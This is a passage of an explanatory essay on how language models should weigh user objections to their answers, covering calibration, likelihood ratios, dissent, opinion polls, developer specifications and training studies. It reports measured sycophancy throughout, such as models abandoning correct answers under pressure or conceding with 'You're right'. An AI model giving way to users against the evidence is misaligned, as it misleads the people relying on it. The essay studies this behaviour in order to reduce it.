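Newer tests support the prediction for simple facts. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gave 22 models multiple-choice questions and measured each option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. When the models were wrong, they leaned toward popular options. One measure of this bias was 49.9% when the wrong options were chosen at random and 66.0% when they were the three most popular candidates. The test design may explain part of that rise, since any wrong answer is a popular one when all the wrong options are popular. Accuracy sometimes rose as well, from 29.3% to 33.6% for one small Gemma model, because an unrelated famous name is easy to rule out.

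Asking a second chatbot may not bring up the rarer account. *The One-Word Census* (2026) ranked 105 models by how unusual their answers were relative to the other models' answers, measured in bits. An answer that half of the others give scores 1 bit, and one that a quarter give scores 2. All but 13 models averaged 2.11 bits or less, which corresponds to answers that roughly a quarter of the others also gave. The most unusual model, Microsoft's Phi-4, averaged 5.30 bits, and 32% of its answers were unique to it. A high score doesn't mean the answers were good.

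A lack of sources counts more heavily against a user's claim the more sources there would be if the claim were true. Suppose a user reports that a flood destroyed a village mill in 1890, and no web page mentions it. The chance of finding no page might be 90% if the flood happened, compared with close to 100% if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.9, and the lack of pages barely counts against the user. If someone claims that an earthquake flattened central Paris in 1990, the same lack of pages is nearly conclusive evidence against the claim. A model could give both claims a very low probability, and a rule based on probability would then resist them equally.

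### Open disputes and closed ones

Physicists have argued for decades over what quantum mechanics implies about the world. Suppose 70% of them favour one interpretation and 30% another, and a model has learned these shares exactly. If it always gives its most probable answer, it will name the first interpretation every time, and its answers won't reflect the 30% who favour the other. If post-training then raises the probability of that answer from 0.70 to 0.95, a rule of holding firm above 0.90 will make the model defend one side of an open dispute as firmly as it would defend the boiling point of water.

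The model can avoid this by saying whether physicists agree on an interpretation, rather than which one is right. Which one is right is an open question, but the state of agreement is well documented, so the model can hold firm on it. It should then push back on a user who insists that the matter is settled, whichever side they take.

Models also tend to look more knowledgeable about open questions than they are. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models how likely 254 statements were, such as whether the Doomsday Clock would stand at 60 seconds or less to midnight by a certain date. The statements came from a prediction market where people bet play money on events. The leading commercial models at first seemed to be 35.8% better than small models. On questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, the gap was only 8.9%, so much of the apparent skill was probably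 knowledge of how things had turned out. The models also did substantially worse than the market, even when Douven used the market's prices from each model's cutoff date. Expert disputes differ from bets on the news, but in both cases the training text doesn't yet contain the answer.

The case for firmness is strong when experts have examined a claim and rejected it. Researchers compared large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found no higher rate of autism among the vaccinated. Those studies could have found a link, so their agreement is good evidence against one. A user who repeats the claim that vaccines cause autism without addressing the studies gives the model no reason to change its answer.

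A model may assign the same low probability to a claim that a hundred researchers tested and rejected as to one that nobody has examined. To tell them apart, it has to recall or find the tests. If it can name them, it can also give the user a better reason for rejecting the claim than "most sources disagree".

### Ulcers, and the dissenters nobody remembers

Critics of firmness often point to dissenters who turned out to be right, and a favourite example is the cause of stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed excess acid, often along with stress. Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, had noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples in 1979. He and Barry Marshall, a young doctor, then found them in most patients with ulcers, but many specialists were sceptical. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, and developed gastritis, an inflammation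 of the stomach lining.

Marshall did not develop an ulcer, though popular versions of the story often suggest he did. The stronger evidence came from later trials, several of which had found by 1990 that ulcers returned far less often in patients whose infection had cleared. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection, and in 2005 Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize. They were not right about every ulcer, since aspirin and similar painkillers cause many of the others. Most people who carry the bacterium never get an ulcer.

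A model trained on the medical text of 1983 would have given a very high probability to acid as the cause of ulcers. If it held firm on high-probability answers, it would have needed unusually strong evidence from Marshall to change its answer. That was defensible in 1983, because finding bacteria in people with ulcers had not shown that the bacteria caused them. A model that still resisted in 1990 would have been ignoring good trials. The case therefore supports changing an answer in response to strong evidence, but not merely because someone dissents.

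Defenders reply that people remember the dissenters who were right and forget those who were wrong. Suppose that 10,010 people challenge an established view and 10 are right. If people remember nine of those 10 but only 10 of the 10,000 who were wrong, dissenters will seem to be right almost half the time, when the true figure is about one in a thousand.

Douven mentions a similar bias in favor of majorities. He notes that crowds' reputation for wisdom may partly reflect "selective attention to striking successes", because in large studies of forecasters a simple average often beats a randomly chosen forecaster by only a modest margin. Famous cases are therefore a poor guide to how far to trust either dissenters or majorities.

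One true story of vindication shows that some dissenters are right, but not what share of them are, and that share matters a great deal. Suppose a dissenter offers evidence that is 50 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false.

| Share of such dissenters who are right | Chance that this one is right, given the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 34% |
| 1 in 10 | 85% |

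Estimating how often dissenters are right requires choosing a group to count, which is difficult. The share who are right may be tiny among strangers who tell a chatbot that medicine is wrong about ulcers, but it is surely much higher among hospital doctors with tissue samples, such as Warren and Marshall. Nobody has good figures for either group.

The majority view has since changed, and today's training text overwhelmingly describes *H. pylori* as a major cause of ulcers. A model that holds firm on high-probability answers would have resisted Marshall's claim in 1983, but it would now stand by his finding when users blame stress alone.

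### Answers that are more popular than expected

A way to spot when a minority is right would help. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed one for groups of people in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

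Suppose that 65% of people answer yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average people expect 75% to do so. "No" wins because it gets 35% when people expected only 25%, and it is the correct answer, since the capital is Harrisburg. Those who wrongly say yes mostly know only that Philadelphia is a large, famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that the mistake is common, so they expect to be in the minority.

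The theory behind this compares two possible worlds. In a hypothetical example, 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. Everyone knows both figures but not which world they live in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% of people will say yes. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60% say yes, which is below the average prediction. The majority says yes in both worlds, so the majority answer alone doesn't show which world is the real one.

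Prelec and colleagues use two hypothetical groups of ideal reasoners to prove that confidence can't solve the problem either. The predictions in the last row follow from their figures.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
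| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes | 81% | 42% |

The right answers are opposite, but the votes and the confidence are identical, and only the predictions differ. "Conceptually there's something missing in confidence," Prelec told a reporter in Scientific American's *Hive Mind*.

An answer probability combines something like votes with something like confidence, but it too omits what the people who wrote the text thought other people believed. A sentence such as "many people think the capital is Philadelphia, but it is Harrisburg" contains that information. A model trained on such sentences may be able to report the common mistake if asked, but the probability of its answer doesn't show whether the mistake is common.

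The method depends on people's predictions reflecting their own knowledge, and psychologists have found that predictions do reflect it. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) describes a study in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". About half agreed, and they expected 61% of other students to agree too. Those who refused expected only 30% to agree.

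In tests on 490 questions, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer. The improvement was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The method also helped with the prices of artworks. An average art professional had about a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority did so only about 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counts that shared knowledge once per voter. A similar problem arises in training text when thousands of writers start from the same assumption.

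The method can select false fringe claims. If 12% of people believed that the Moon landings were fake and the public expected only 5% to believe it, the method would select the hoax claim. Its proof assumes that people know how many would give each answer in each possible world, but they may badly misjudge the number of conspiracy theorists. The method also can't recover knowledge that hardly anyone has. In 1983, very few doctors had any evidence about bacteria and ulcers, so even a perfect poll of the profession would have yielded little useful information.

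Researchers have tried a version of the surprisingly popular method on language models, with poor results. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the correct answer has a smaller average lead with this method than with a simple majority vote. In a simulation of four models choosing between two answers, the majority was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular answer 79.9%. An inverted method, which calculates expectations as if the other models had answered differently, reached 90.5%. Ai and colleagues suggest that language models share fewer biases than human crowds, so the original method has less to correct.

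That explanation may be too generous to the models. Ai and colleagues worked out the expected answers from how often the models agreed across a whole set of questions, after shuffling the option labels. They never asked a model to predict what others would say. An average across questions contains nothing specific to Philadelphia, so it leaves out the knowledge that made the method work for people. The models also made the same mistakes, with at least two of four choosing the same wrong option on 13,886 exam questions. On those questions, the majority was right only 17.2% of the time, the inverted method 18.7%, and a method that gave more weight to the models it estimated to be more accurate 24.8%. These questions are unusually hard because they were selected for shared errors.

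In a fairer test, which would be cheap to run, each model would give its own answer and estimate the share of other models, or of people, that would give the same answer.

### Whose values?

The surprisingly popular method looks for a correct answer, but questions of value usually have no established one. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls on subjects such as guns, religion and privacy. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to the options with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it.

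Their similarity score takes into account how far apart two answers are. For a question with $N$ options in order,

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1},$$

where $W$ is the smallest average number of steps by which one set of answers has to shift to match the other. Suppose the four options run from "a great deal" to "not at all" and everyone in a group chooses "a great deal". A model that always chooses the next option scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and one that always chooses "not at all" scores 0.

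On most topics, the models' opinions matched the US public's about as well as Democrats' and Republicans' opinions match each other on climate change. Training on human feedback tended to make the match worse. OpenAI's ada, an early model trained without human feedback, scored 0.81 with very conservative Americans and 0.79 with very liberal ones. The later text-davinci-003, which was trained with it, scored 0.66 and 0.71. All the models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped only a little.

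Those models are long obsolete, and their political leanings may tell us little about current ones, but one result is still directly relevant to the rule. Text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of its probability to approving of Joe Biden, although Americans were deeply divided on the question. A rule based on probability would have made the model defend that opinion more firmly than many facts.

Bayes' rule doesn't help with disputed values, because the threshold $p/(1-p)$ requires a probability that the answer is right. A Jain user who says that eating potatoes is wrong, because pulling up a root kills the plant and small creatures in the soil, is offering a moral reason. A model can check whether harvesting kills the plant, but there is no record of past right and wrong answers from which to calibrate a probability for "it is wrong". A high probability for a moral view mostly means that the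 view is common in the training text or popular with the people who rated the model's answers.

A model that gives way to every user is no better, because it repeats each user's opinion, telling the Jain that eating potatoes is wrong and the next user that it is fine. Santurkar and colleagues warn that models which adapt too readily could create echo chambers. They also don't recommend matching the public's opinions exactly, because a group may hold racist views. A model can instead hold firm on the facts, including the fact that people disagree, and explain the reasons on each side. For instance, there is a right answer about what Jains traditionally eat, and the model should keep to it even if a user finds it odd.

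### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Objectivity remains a strong default, according to *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026). Users and developers can ask a model to take a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses the user would prefer it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the new version.

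*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes warnings against a model that decides for itself "what future society should choose". OpenAI wants models to point out facts and consequences a user may have missed, then leave the decision to the user. When values are disputed, this is a reason not to press the majority's view on someone who has heard the arguments and still disagrees.

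A model can respect a person's values without treating every related claim as unsettled. The version from a year earlier (OpenAI, 2025) includes a request for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful. The recommended answer cites major medical bodies' findings that the practice lacks scientific validity, then adds that the criticism does not condemn any religion or group.

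Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models separates questions in much the same way. Where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information and generally not to volunteer its own opinion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state the answer plainly, even if some people don't welcome it. Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence and sound reasoning, even when that contradicts official scientific or government bodies.

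This last instruction matters for minority views because official positions can lag behind the evidence. A model following it in 1990 could have told ulcer patients about the antibiotic trials four years before the American panel endorsed the treatment. But the model could also mistake a clever fringe argument for good evidence, and a user who wants to discredit vaccines will try to supply one. An official body's view is itself evidence, often strong, so departing from it should require evidence like the antibiotic trials, not just a confident user.

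Both companies' guidance depends on the model first working out what kind of question it faces, and users often dispute this. Someone who believes vaccines cause autism will say the evidence is ambiguous, and someone certain of one interpretation of quantum mechanics will say the evidence is clear. More examples of borderline cases would help. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

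## Choosing a rule for holding or yielding, and checking it

Developers who follow guidance like OpenAI's and Anthropic's still have to decide how easily a model should change its answer in a particular product. No fixed rule is best for every group of users, so it makes sense to consider first who the users are. A model that rarely changes its answer does well if most of the people who object are wrong, but does harm if most of them are right.

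### How often are objections right?

Let $r$ be the share of right challenges, the fraction of disagreements in which the user is right and the model wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model is right in all the others. A model with correct-update rate $U$ and wrong-flip rate $F$ then ends up with the right answer in a share

$$A = rU + (1-r)(1-F)$$

of disagreements. The models that Nee and colleagues compared include a resistant one, GPT-4o mini, which accepted 31.6% of right corrections and gave up 3.9% of its right answers after wrong suggestions. The same rates were 99.8% and 47.6% for the permissive Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 79.9% and 8.3% for the selective GPT-4o. The table puts these rates into the formula.

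| Share of right challenges | GPT-4o mini ends up right | GPT-4o ends up right | Claude 3.5 Haiku ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | 91% | 55% |
| 20% | 83% | 89% | 62% |
| 50% | 64% | 86% | 76% |
| 75% | 48% | 83% | 88% |

Compared with Haiku, GPT-4o mini keeps 43.7 more of every 100 right answers (47.6 − 3.9) but accepts 68.2 fewer of every 100 right corrections (99.8 − 31.6). If $r$ is the share of challenges that are right, the two models tie when $43.7(1-r) = 68.2r$, which gives $r$ = 43.7/(43.7 + 68.2), or about 39%. Below that share, GPT-4o mini, the more resistant model, does better. By the same calculation, GPT-4o, the selective model, beats GPT-4o mini when $r$ is above 4.4/(4.4 + 48.3), or 8%, and beats Haiku when $r$ is below 39.3/(39.3 + 19.9), or 66%.

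These break-even points are rough, because each model's rates come from its own set of right and wrong answers. Over 1,665 trials, GPT-4o was wrong 278 times, GPT-4o mini 348 times and Haiku 451 times. Haiku's extra mistakes may include easier questions, where any model would recognise the right option once a user named it. A fairer comparison would give all three models the same wrong answers to defend. $r$ also depends on the model. If users had objected to every answer in this test, 17% of the challenges to GPT-4o would have been right, compared with 27% of those to Haiku.

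The formula can also show whether a change to a single model helps. Li and colleagues' training cut Qwen3-8B's wrong flips by 49 points and its correct updates by 27, so the training helps overall if fewer than 49/(49 + 27), or 64%, of challenges are right.

There are few good estimates of $r$ for real users. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), people whose view the assistant had disputed pushed back on 23.8% of the assistant's positions that an AI judge rated incorrect and 19.3% of those it rated correct, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. If the assistant is right in 80% of such disputes, about 24% of these objections are to wrong positions. With another model as judge and a smaller sample, the two rates were 27% and 14%, which would raise the 24% to about a third. The share of challenges that are right would be somewhat lower, since a user can reject a wrong answer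 in favour of another wrong one.

Developers often test with language models that play the user, but these would give a misleading estimate. The simulated user in that study pushed back on 48.8% of incorrect positions and 21.1% of correct ones, so it was much better than people at objecting only when the position was wrong. It is safer to have someone check a sample of real disagreements, and to repeat the check each time the model changes.

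A single figure for a whole product can also hide large differences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes an expert in Italian comics who kept testing a model until it made something up, and another user who dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda. Separate estimates for each subject would help. Asking users how sure they are may help too. In *ChatBench* (2025), which studied people answering test questions with a chatbot, more confident users were more often right, at least within each set of questions. But those users had no reason to exaggerate their confidence, and someone trying to mislead a model can claim to be certain.

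### The steps in order

The first step is to calibrate the model's probability for its answer, taken from before the user objected, against marked answers on the same subject. Calibration can change whether the model should hold or yield. GPT-4o's answers about names in the altered-document experiment had an average probability of 0.85, but only 44.5% were right. Suppose a user disputes one of them, only two answers are possible, and the objection is four times as likely if the model is wrong as if it is right. Starting from 0.85, the model would still have a 59% chance of being right and should hold, but starting from the calibrated 0.445, it would have only a 17% chance and should yield.

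Calibration has failed when answers on a new subject are right much less often than their probabilities predict. Pham and Tran saw this when they applied a system fitted on Wikidata questions to the altered-document questions. With Llama 3.1, the system gave its answers an average probability of 0.49, but only 18% were right.

The next step is to lower the probability if the fact could have changed since the knowledge cutoff. Calibration alone can't do this, because the marked examples may be as old as the training text. A developer can check this step by testing the model on a mixture of facts that have changed and facts that never do. The reduction is too small if the model's mistakes are mostly answers that used to be right, and too large if the model starts to hedge about stable facts such as the capital of the UK.

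The next step is to check whether the sources behind the answer are independent. A well-calibrated probability already allows for copying on average, but it doesn't show which answers depend on a single press release. A model can seldom list its training sources, but it can look up where a claim began. Pages that share an odd phrase or the same mistake, or that all cite one report, may not be independent. Consulting other chatbots is not a good substitute for this check. Even when Nee and colleagues weighted seven models' votes by each model's record on similar questions, the result was less than one point more accurate than the best single model.

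The model should then examine the user's reasons. Nee and colleagues recommend that a model identify the exact evidence that made it change its answer, which makes it harder to count the user's persistence or annoyance as evidence. Models seem better at recognising whether evidence supports a claim than at judging how much it should count. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models invented findings, for example that a drug related to the one in question makes a gene more active. On average, every model moved toward the claim after supporting findings and away after contrary ones, but some moved much further than others on the same findings.

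This step fails if rewording an objection changes the outcome. When users suggested the right answer in three different wordings, Gemma3-4B responded the same way to all three on only 7.8% of questions, and Qwen3-4B on 59.8%. The step also fails if the model pays more attention to who supplies a reason than to the reason itself. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* gave four models accurate notes that should have corrected their mistakes. The models' correction rates were 7 to 15 percentage points lower when the note began "I think" than when it came as a reference note. Some caution about notes from strangers is sensible, but a model needs less of it when it can check the note.

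If the answer can be looked up, the model should search before it decides. A current price list can settle a dispute that the answer probability and the user's word can't settle. The search terms should be neutral, because searching for "bus fare $2" is likely to bring up old pages. To find out whether the model searches often enough, a developer can check by hand a sample of high-probability answers that the model did not look up. If more are wrong than the calibrated probabilities predict, the model needs to search more.

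Finally, the model should hold its answer, yield, or state both views and say how much support each has and from whom. Stating both suits open disputes and cases where the remaining evidence is closely balanced. If the model also does this for settled facts, it avoids being wrong but doesn't give a useful answer.

A model can rightly hold its answer and still undermine it with poor wording. In *Room to Reconsider*, a small model called OLMo-2 began 80% of its replies to objections with a concession such as "You're right", although it gave up only about 20% of its right answers. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that the structure and phrasing of a model's objection are related to how well it corrects people's beliefs, so it seems sensible for a model that holds its answer to say so plainly in its first sentence.

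### Holding an answer while checking it

A model can be firm about an answer and still willing to check it. These two decisions need different thresholds. If $q$ is the chance that the answer is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong answer and $k$ the cost of a check that would catch the error, the check is worthwhile when

$$(1-q)L > k.$$

Suppose giving a wrong drug dose is as bad as running 10,000 searches. At $q$ = 0.99, the expected loss from answering without searching equals that of 100 searches, so the model should run one. It can keep its confidence at 0.99 while it searches.

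*Room to Reconsider* shows how much checking can help on questions that a model can work out. After an objection that contained no information, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers when it had 96 tokens to reply and 43.2% when it had 1,024. With the longer limit, it also gave up more of its right answers, 13.6% compared with 8.4%. On a set of school science questions, it gave up 3.6% of its right answers at both limits, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 21.3% to 49.6%. In the few replies that even the longer limit cut off, the model gave up 38.7% of its right answers, compared with 12.4% when it could finish.

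The length of the reply also affects whether making a model firmer makes it less likely to correct its errors. When replies were short, internal signals that predicted which wrong answers a model would correct also helped predict which right answers it would abandon, but with full replies they did not. So a developer who wants a firmer model should first let it finish its reasoning. Telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect, at least with short replies.

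More reasoning is less helpful when the user has supplied a false claim to reason about. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), asking models to think step by step often made sycophancy worse. Even with full replies and an objection that offered no argument, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers it had given a probability of at least 0.90. A rule for high-probability answers would be useful here, because "are you sure?" gives a model no reason to change its answer if it has redone the work and got the same result.

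### When one mistake costs more than the other

Yielding wrongly and holding wrongly are seldom equally bad. If they cost $C_Y$ and $C_H$, the model should change its answer when the objection's likelihood ratio satisfies

$$R > \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{C_Y}{C_H}.$$

A rule based only on the probability that an answer is right would treat the following two conversations the same way. In both, the model's answer has a 0.95 chance of being right. In the first, a user insists that the maximum dose of a drug is higher than the model said. If wrongly yielding is ten times as bad as wrongly holding, the threshold for yielding rises from 19 to 190. In the second, the model says that a dish contains no nuts and the user says it does. Wrongly holding could kill someone, while wrongly yielding means someone misses a meal. Even if wrongly holding were only ten times as bad, the threshold would fall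 to 1.9, which is less than the weight of an ordinary passenger's word in the bus fare example.

Which model a developer should pick also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If wrongly yielding and wrongly holding are equally bad, GPT-4o mini does better than Haiku until 39% of challenges are right. That threshold rises to about 76% if wrongly yielding is five times as bad as wrongly holding, and falls to about 11% if the reverse is true.

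The model can also state both views or decline to choose. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one $-c$ and either of these 0, the model should commit only when its chance of being right is above $c/(1+c)$, which is one half when $c$ is 1 and 0.9 when $c$ is 9. But not choosing sometimes deserves a score below 0. A nurse who needs a dose in the next minute gets little from a balanced account of two figures, so the product should at least tell her where to find the current label.

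### Systems that keep the sources apart

Pham and Tran built a system that follows several of these steps for questions that come with supplied facts. Before it answers, the model writes down what it knows as short notes that confirm, contradict or add to those facts. It does this six times, because something it knows should turn up every time, while a guess may not. A small network then estimates how likely each note is to be true. The model's answer separates the supplied information from its own knowledge, in the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y." When the task needs a single answer, another program picks one, or declines to answer if none has more than an even chance of being right.

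The operator tells that program what share of documents to expect to be right, $\pi$. The program learned from data in which one document in four was intact, so it multiplies the odds on any answer taken from the document by

$$\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{0.25/0.75}.$$

Suppose such an answer starts with a probability of 0.40, which is too low for the program to give it. If the operator expects 75% of documents to be right, the answer's odds rise ninefold, its probability becomes 0.86, and the program gives it. If the operator expects 10% to be right, the probability falls to 0.18.

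The system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5 and 35.0 with Llama 3.1, measured as right answers minus wrong ones. The best existing methods scored 29.4 and 27.5, respectively. The notes seem to matter most. When Qwen3.5 was given false facts about questions it could answer by itself, it was right only 8.2% of the time if it answered directly, but 67.0% of the time if it wrote notes first. Any system that deals with user objections could likewise have the model set out what it knows before it weighs the objection.

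The system did worse where the model knew little. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen3.5 alone was wrong 60% of the time. The system scored 2.0, while simply reading the supplied text scored 11.4. Raising $\pi$ to 0.99 brought the system up to 8.8, still below the score for reading the text. Users would also see useful notes worded more confidently than the estimates support. For example, a useful note with an even chance of being true gets the wording for a two-thirds chance. Nobody has yet tested the system on people who disagree, for whom $\pi$ would become the share of challenges that are right.

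*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* instead separates pressure from information in the prompt. The model first quotes the words that only press for an answer and the words that carry information. A program then reduces the model's attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information. With Qwen3.5-9B, this cut the rate at which the model followed the user's false claim from 24.5% to 6.0%, and raised the rate at which it followed a supplied passage from 50.5% to 60.2%. Masking the pressure completely made the model less accurate when the user was right, so the method only weakens it.

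A simple instruction explaining the difference between claims and information also helped considerably. In conversations where the model had already answered, it widened the gap between how often the model followed passages and how often it followed false claims from 9 to 39 points, compared with 57 for the full method. However, the test counts following the passage as correct even though the researchers deliberately put a false answer in it. The method may help a pharmacist who pastes in the current drug label, but it would equally help someone who pastes in a forged one.

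### Training on good and bad persuasion

Another remedy is to train models both on disagreements where they should hold firm and on ones where they should yield. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tried an early version in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models argue over trivia questions, trying several replies at each turn, and scored each reply by how many right answers it led to. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using a balance of the two kinds of disagreement.

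Balanced training raised the share of correct answers that Llama 3.1 70B kept under persuasion from 55% to 80%, and the share of valid corrections it accepted from 62% to 69%. Training it only to resist persuasion cut its acceptance of valid corrections to 14%, and didn't make it better at keeping correct answers in this test, partly because some versions refused to answer.

The trained models had learned something close to the rule that critics worry about. The 8B version usually switched if it found the proposed answer more plausible than its own, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96% of its decisions to switch from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. This rule works well for trivia but would not help a specialist whose correction the model finds improbable.

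Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, applied a similar method to Llama 3.1 8B. They tested it on exam questions and on questions where the right option is the safe response to a harmful situation. Each conversation had three rounds of persuasion.

| Training | Exam questions: wrong-flip rate | Exam questions: correct-update rate | Safety questions: wrong-flip rate | Safety questions: correct-update rate |
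|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Only to resist | 7% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| To resist and accept | 74% | 89% | 14% | 70% |

On the safety questions, balanced training removed most of the wrong flips and almost none of the right updates. On the exam questions, the model still gave up nearly three quarters of its right answers, perhaps because a small model has less knowledge. By the break-even formula, the model trained only to resist would be the better choice for exam questions as long as fewer than about 47% of challenges were right. This threshold is high mainly because the balanced model did poorly on those questions.

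Later work suggests that this trade-off is hard to remove through training. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* trained four small models to both resist pressure and accept evidence, but the two abilities did not improve together in 7 of 16 combinations of model and test. *Pigeonholing* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning on conversations with planted errors, some from the user and some from the model.

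Much stronger models show a similar pattern. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5's rates were 78% and 98%. Instructions that warned models only about deferring to users also made them less willing to follow credible sources. Anyone judging a new anti-sycophancy method should therefore check how it affects models' response to corrections from good sources, even if the method never mentions such sources.

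### Five cases

The five cases below could all begin with an answer probability of 0.95, so a rule based on that alone would treat them alike.

| Case | Step that matters most | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| An invented study: a user denies that carbon dioxide is the main driver of climate change and cites a paper that does not exist | The user's reasons, then search | Look for the paper. Hold, say that no such paper turned up, and explain what the measurements show. |
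| A rejected medical claim: a user calls accurate answers about COVID vaccine safety propaganda | Independence of the sources | Hold. Point to trials and safety monitoring by separate groups, and offer to read any study the user has. |
| A specialist correcting a rare fact: an expert in Italian comics says that a book the model named does not exist | Calibration, then search | Look for the book in a library catalogue. Withdraw the title if there is no record of it. |
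| An event after the cutoff: a user says that American forces have captured Venezuela's president | Whether the fact could have changed, then search | Search, and yield if reliable reports confirm it. Without search, give the date of the model's information and neither confirm nor deny the event. |
| A live scientific dispute: a user insists that the many-worlds interpretation is correct | Stating both views | Explain the main interpretations and who supports them. Hold firm only on the fact that physicists disagree. |

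Failing to find a paper is good evidence, but not proof, that it doesn't exist. If a search finds 95 of every 100 real papers and never finds an invented one, an empty result is 20 times as likely when the paper is invented as when it is real. The evidence is weaker if the paper is very new or in a language the search covers badly. Finding the paper wouldn't settle the matter either, since one study seldom outweighs many independent measurements.

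The comics case is easier than it looks because the model doesn't have to trust the expert. The model claimed that a book exists, so it should be able to find a record of it. If it can't, it should withdraw the title, whether the person asking is an expert or a child. The same applies to any invented reference. A well-calibrated model would often have given such titles a low probability.

A model should hold firm only on the claims about vaccines that the evidence supports. A user who says that mRNA COVID vaccines can, in rare cases, cause heart inflammation is right, and a model that treats every criticism of vaccines as misinformation would wrongly correct them.

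In the case of the captured president, a search in the first hour may find only one unfamiliar website reporting the capture. The model should then name the site and say the report is unconfirmed. If the user comes back later that day, the model should search again, even if its first reply is still in the conversation.
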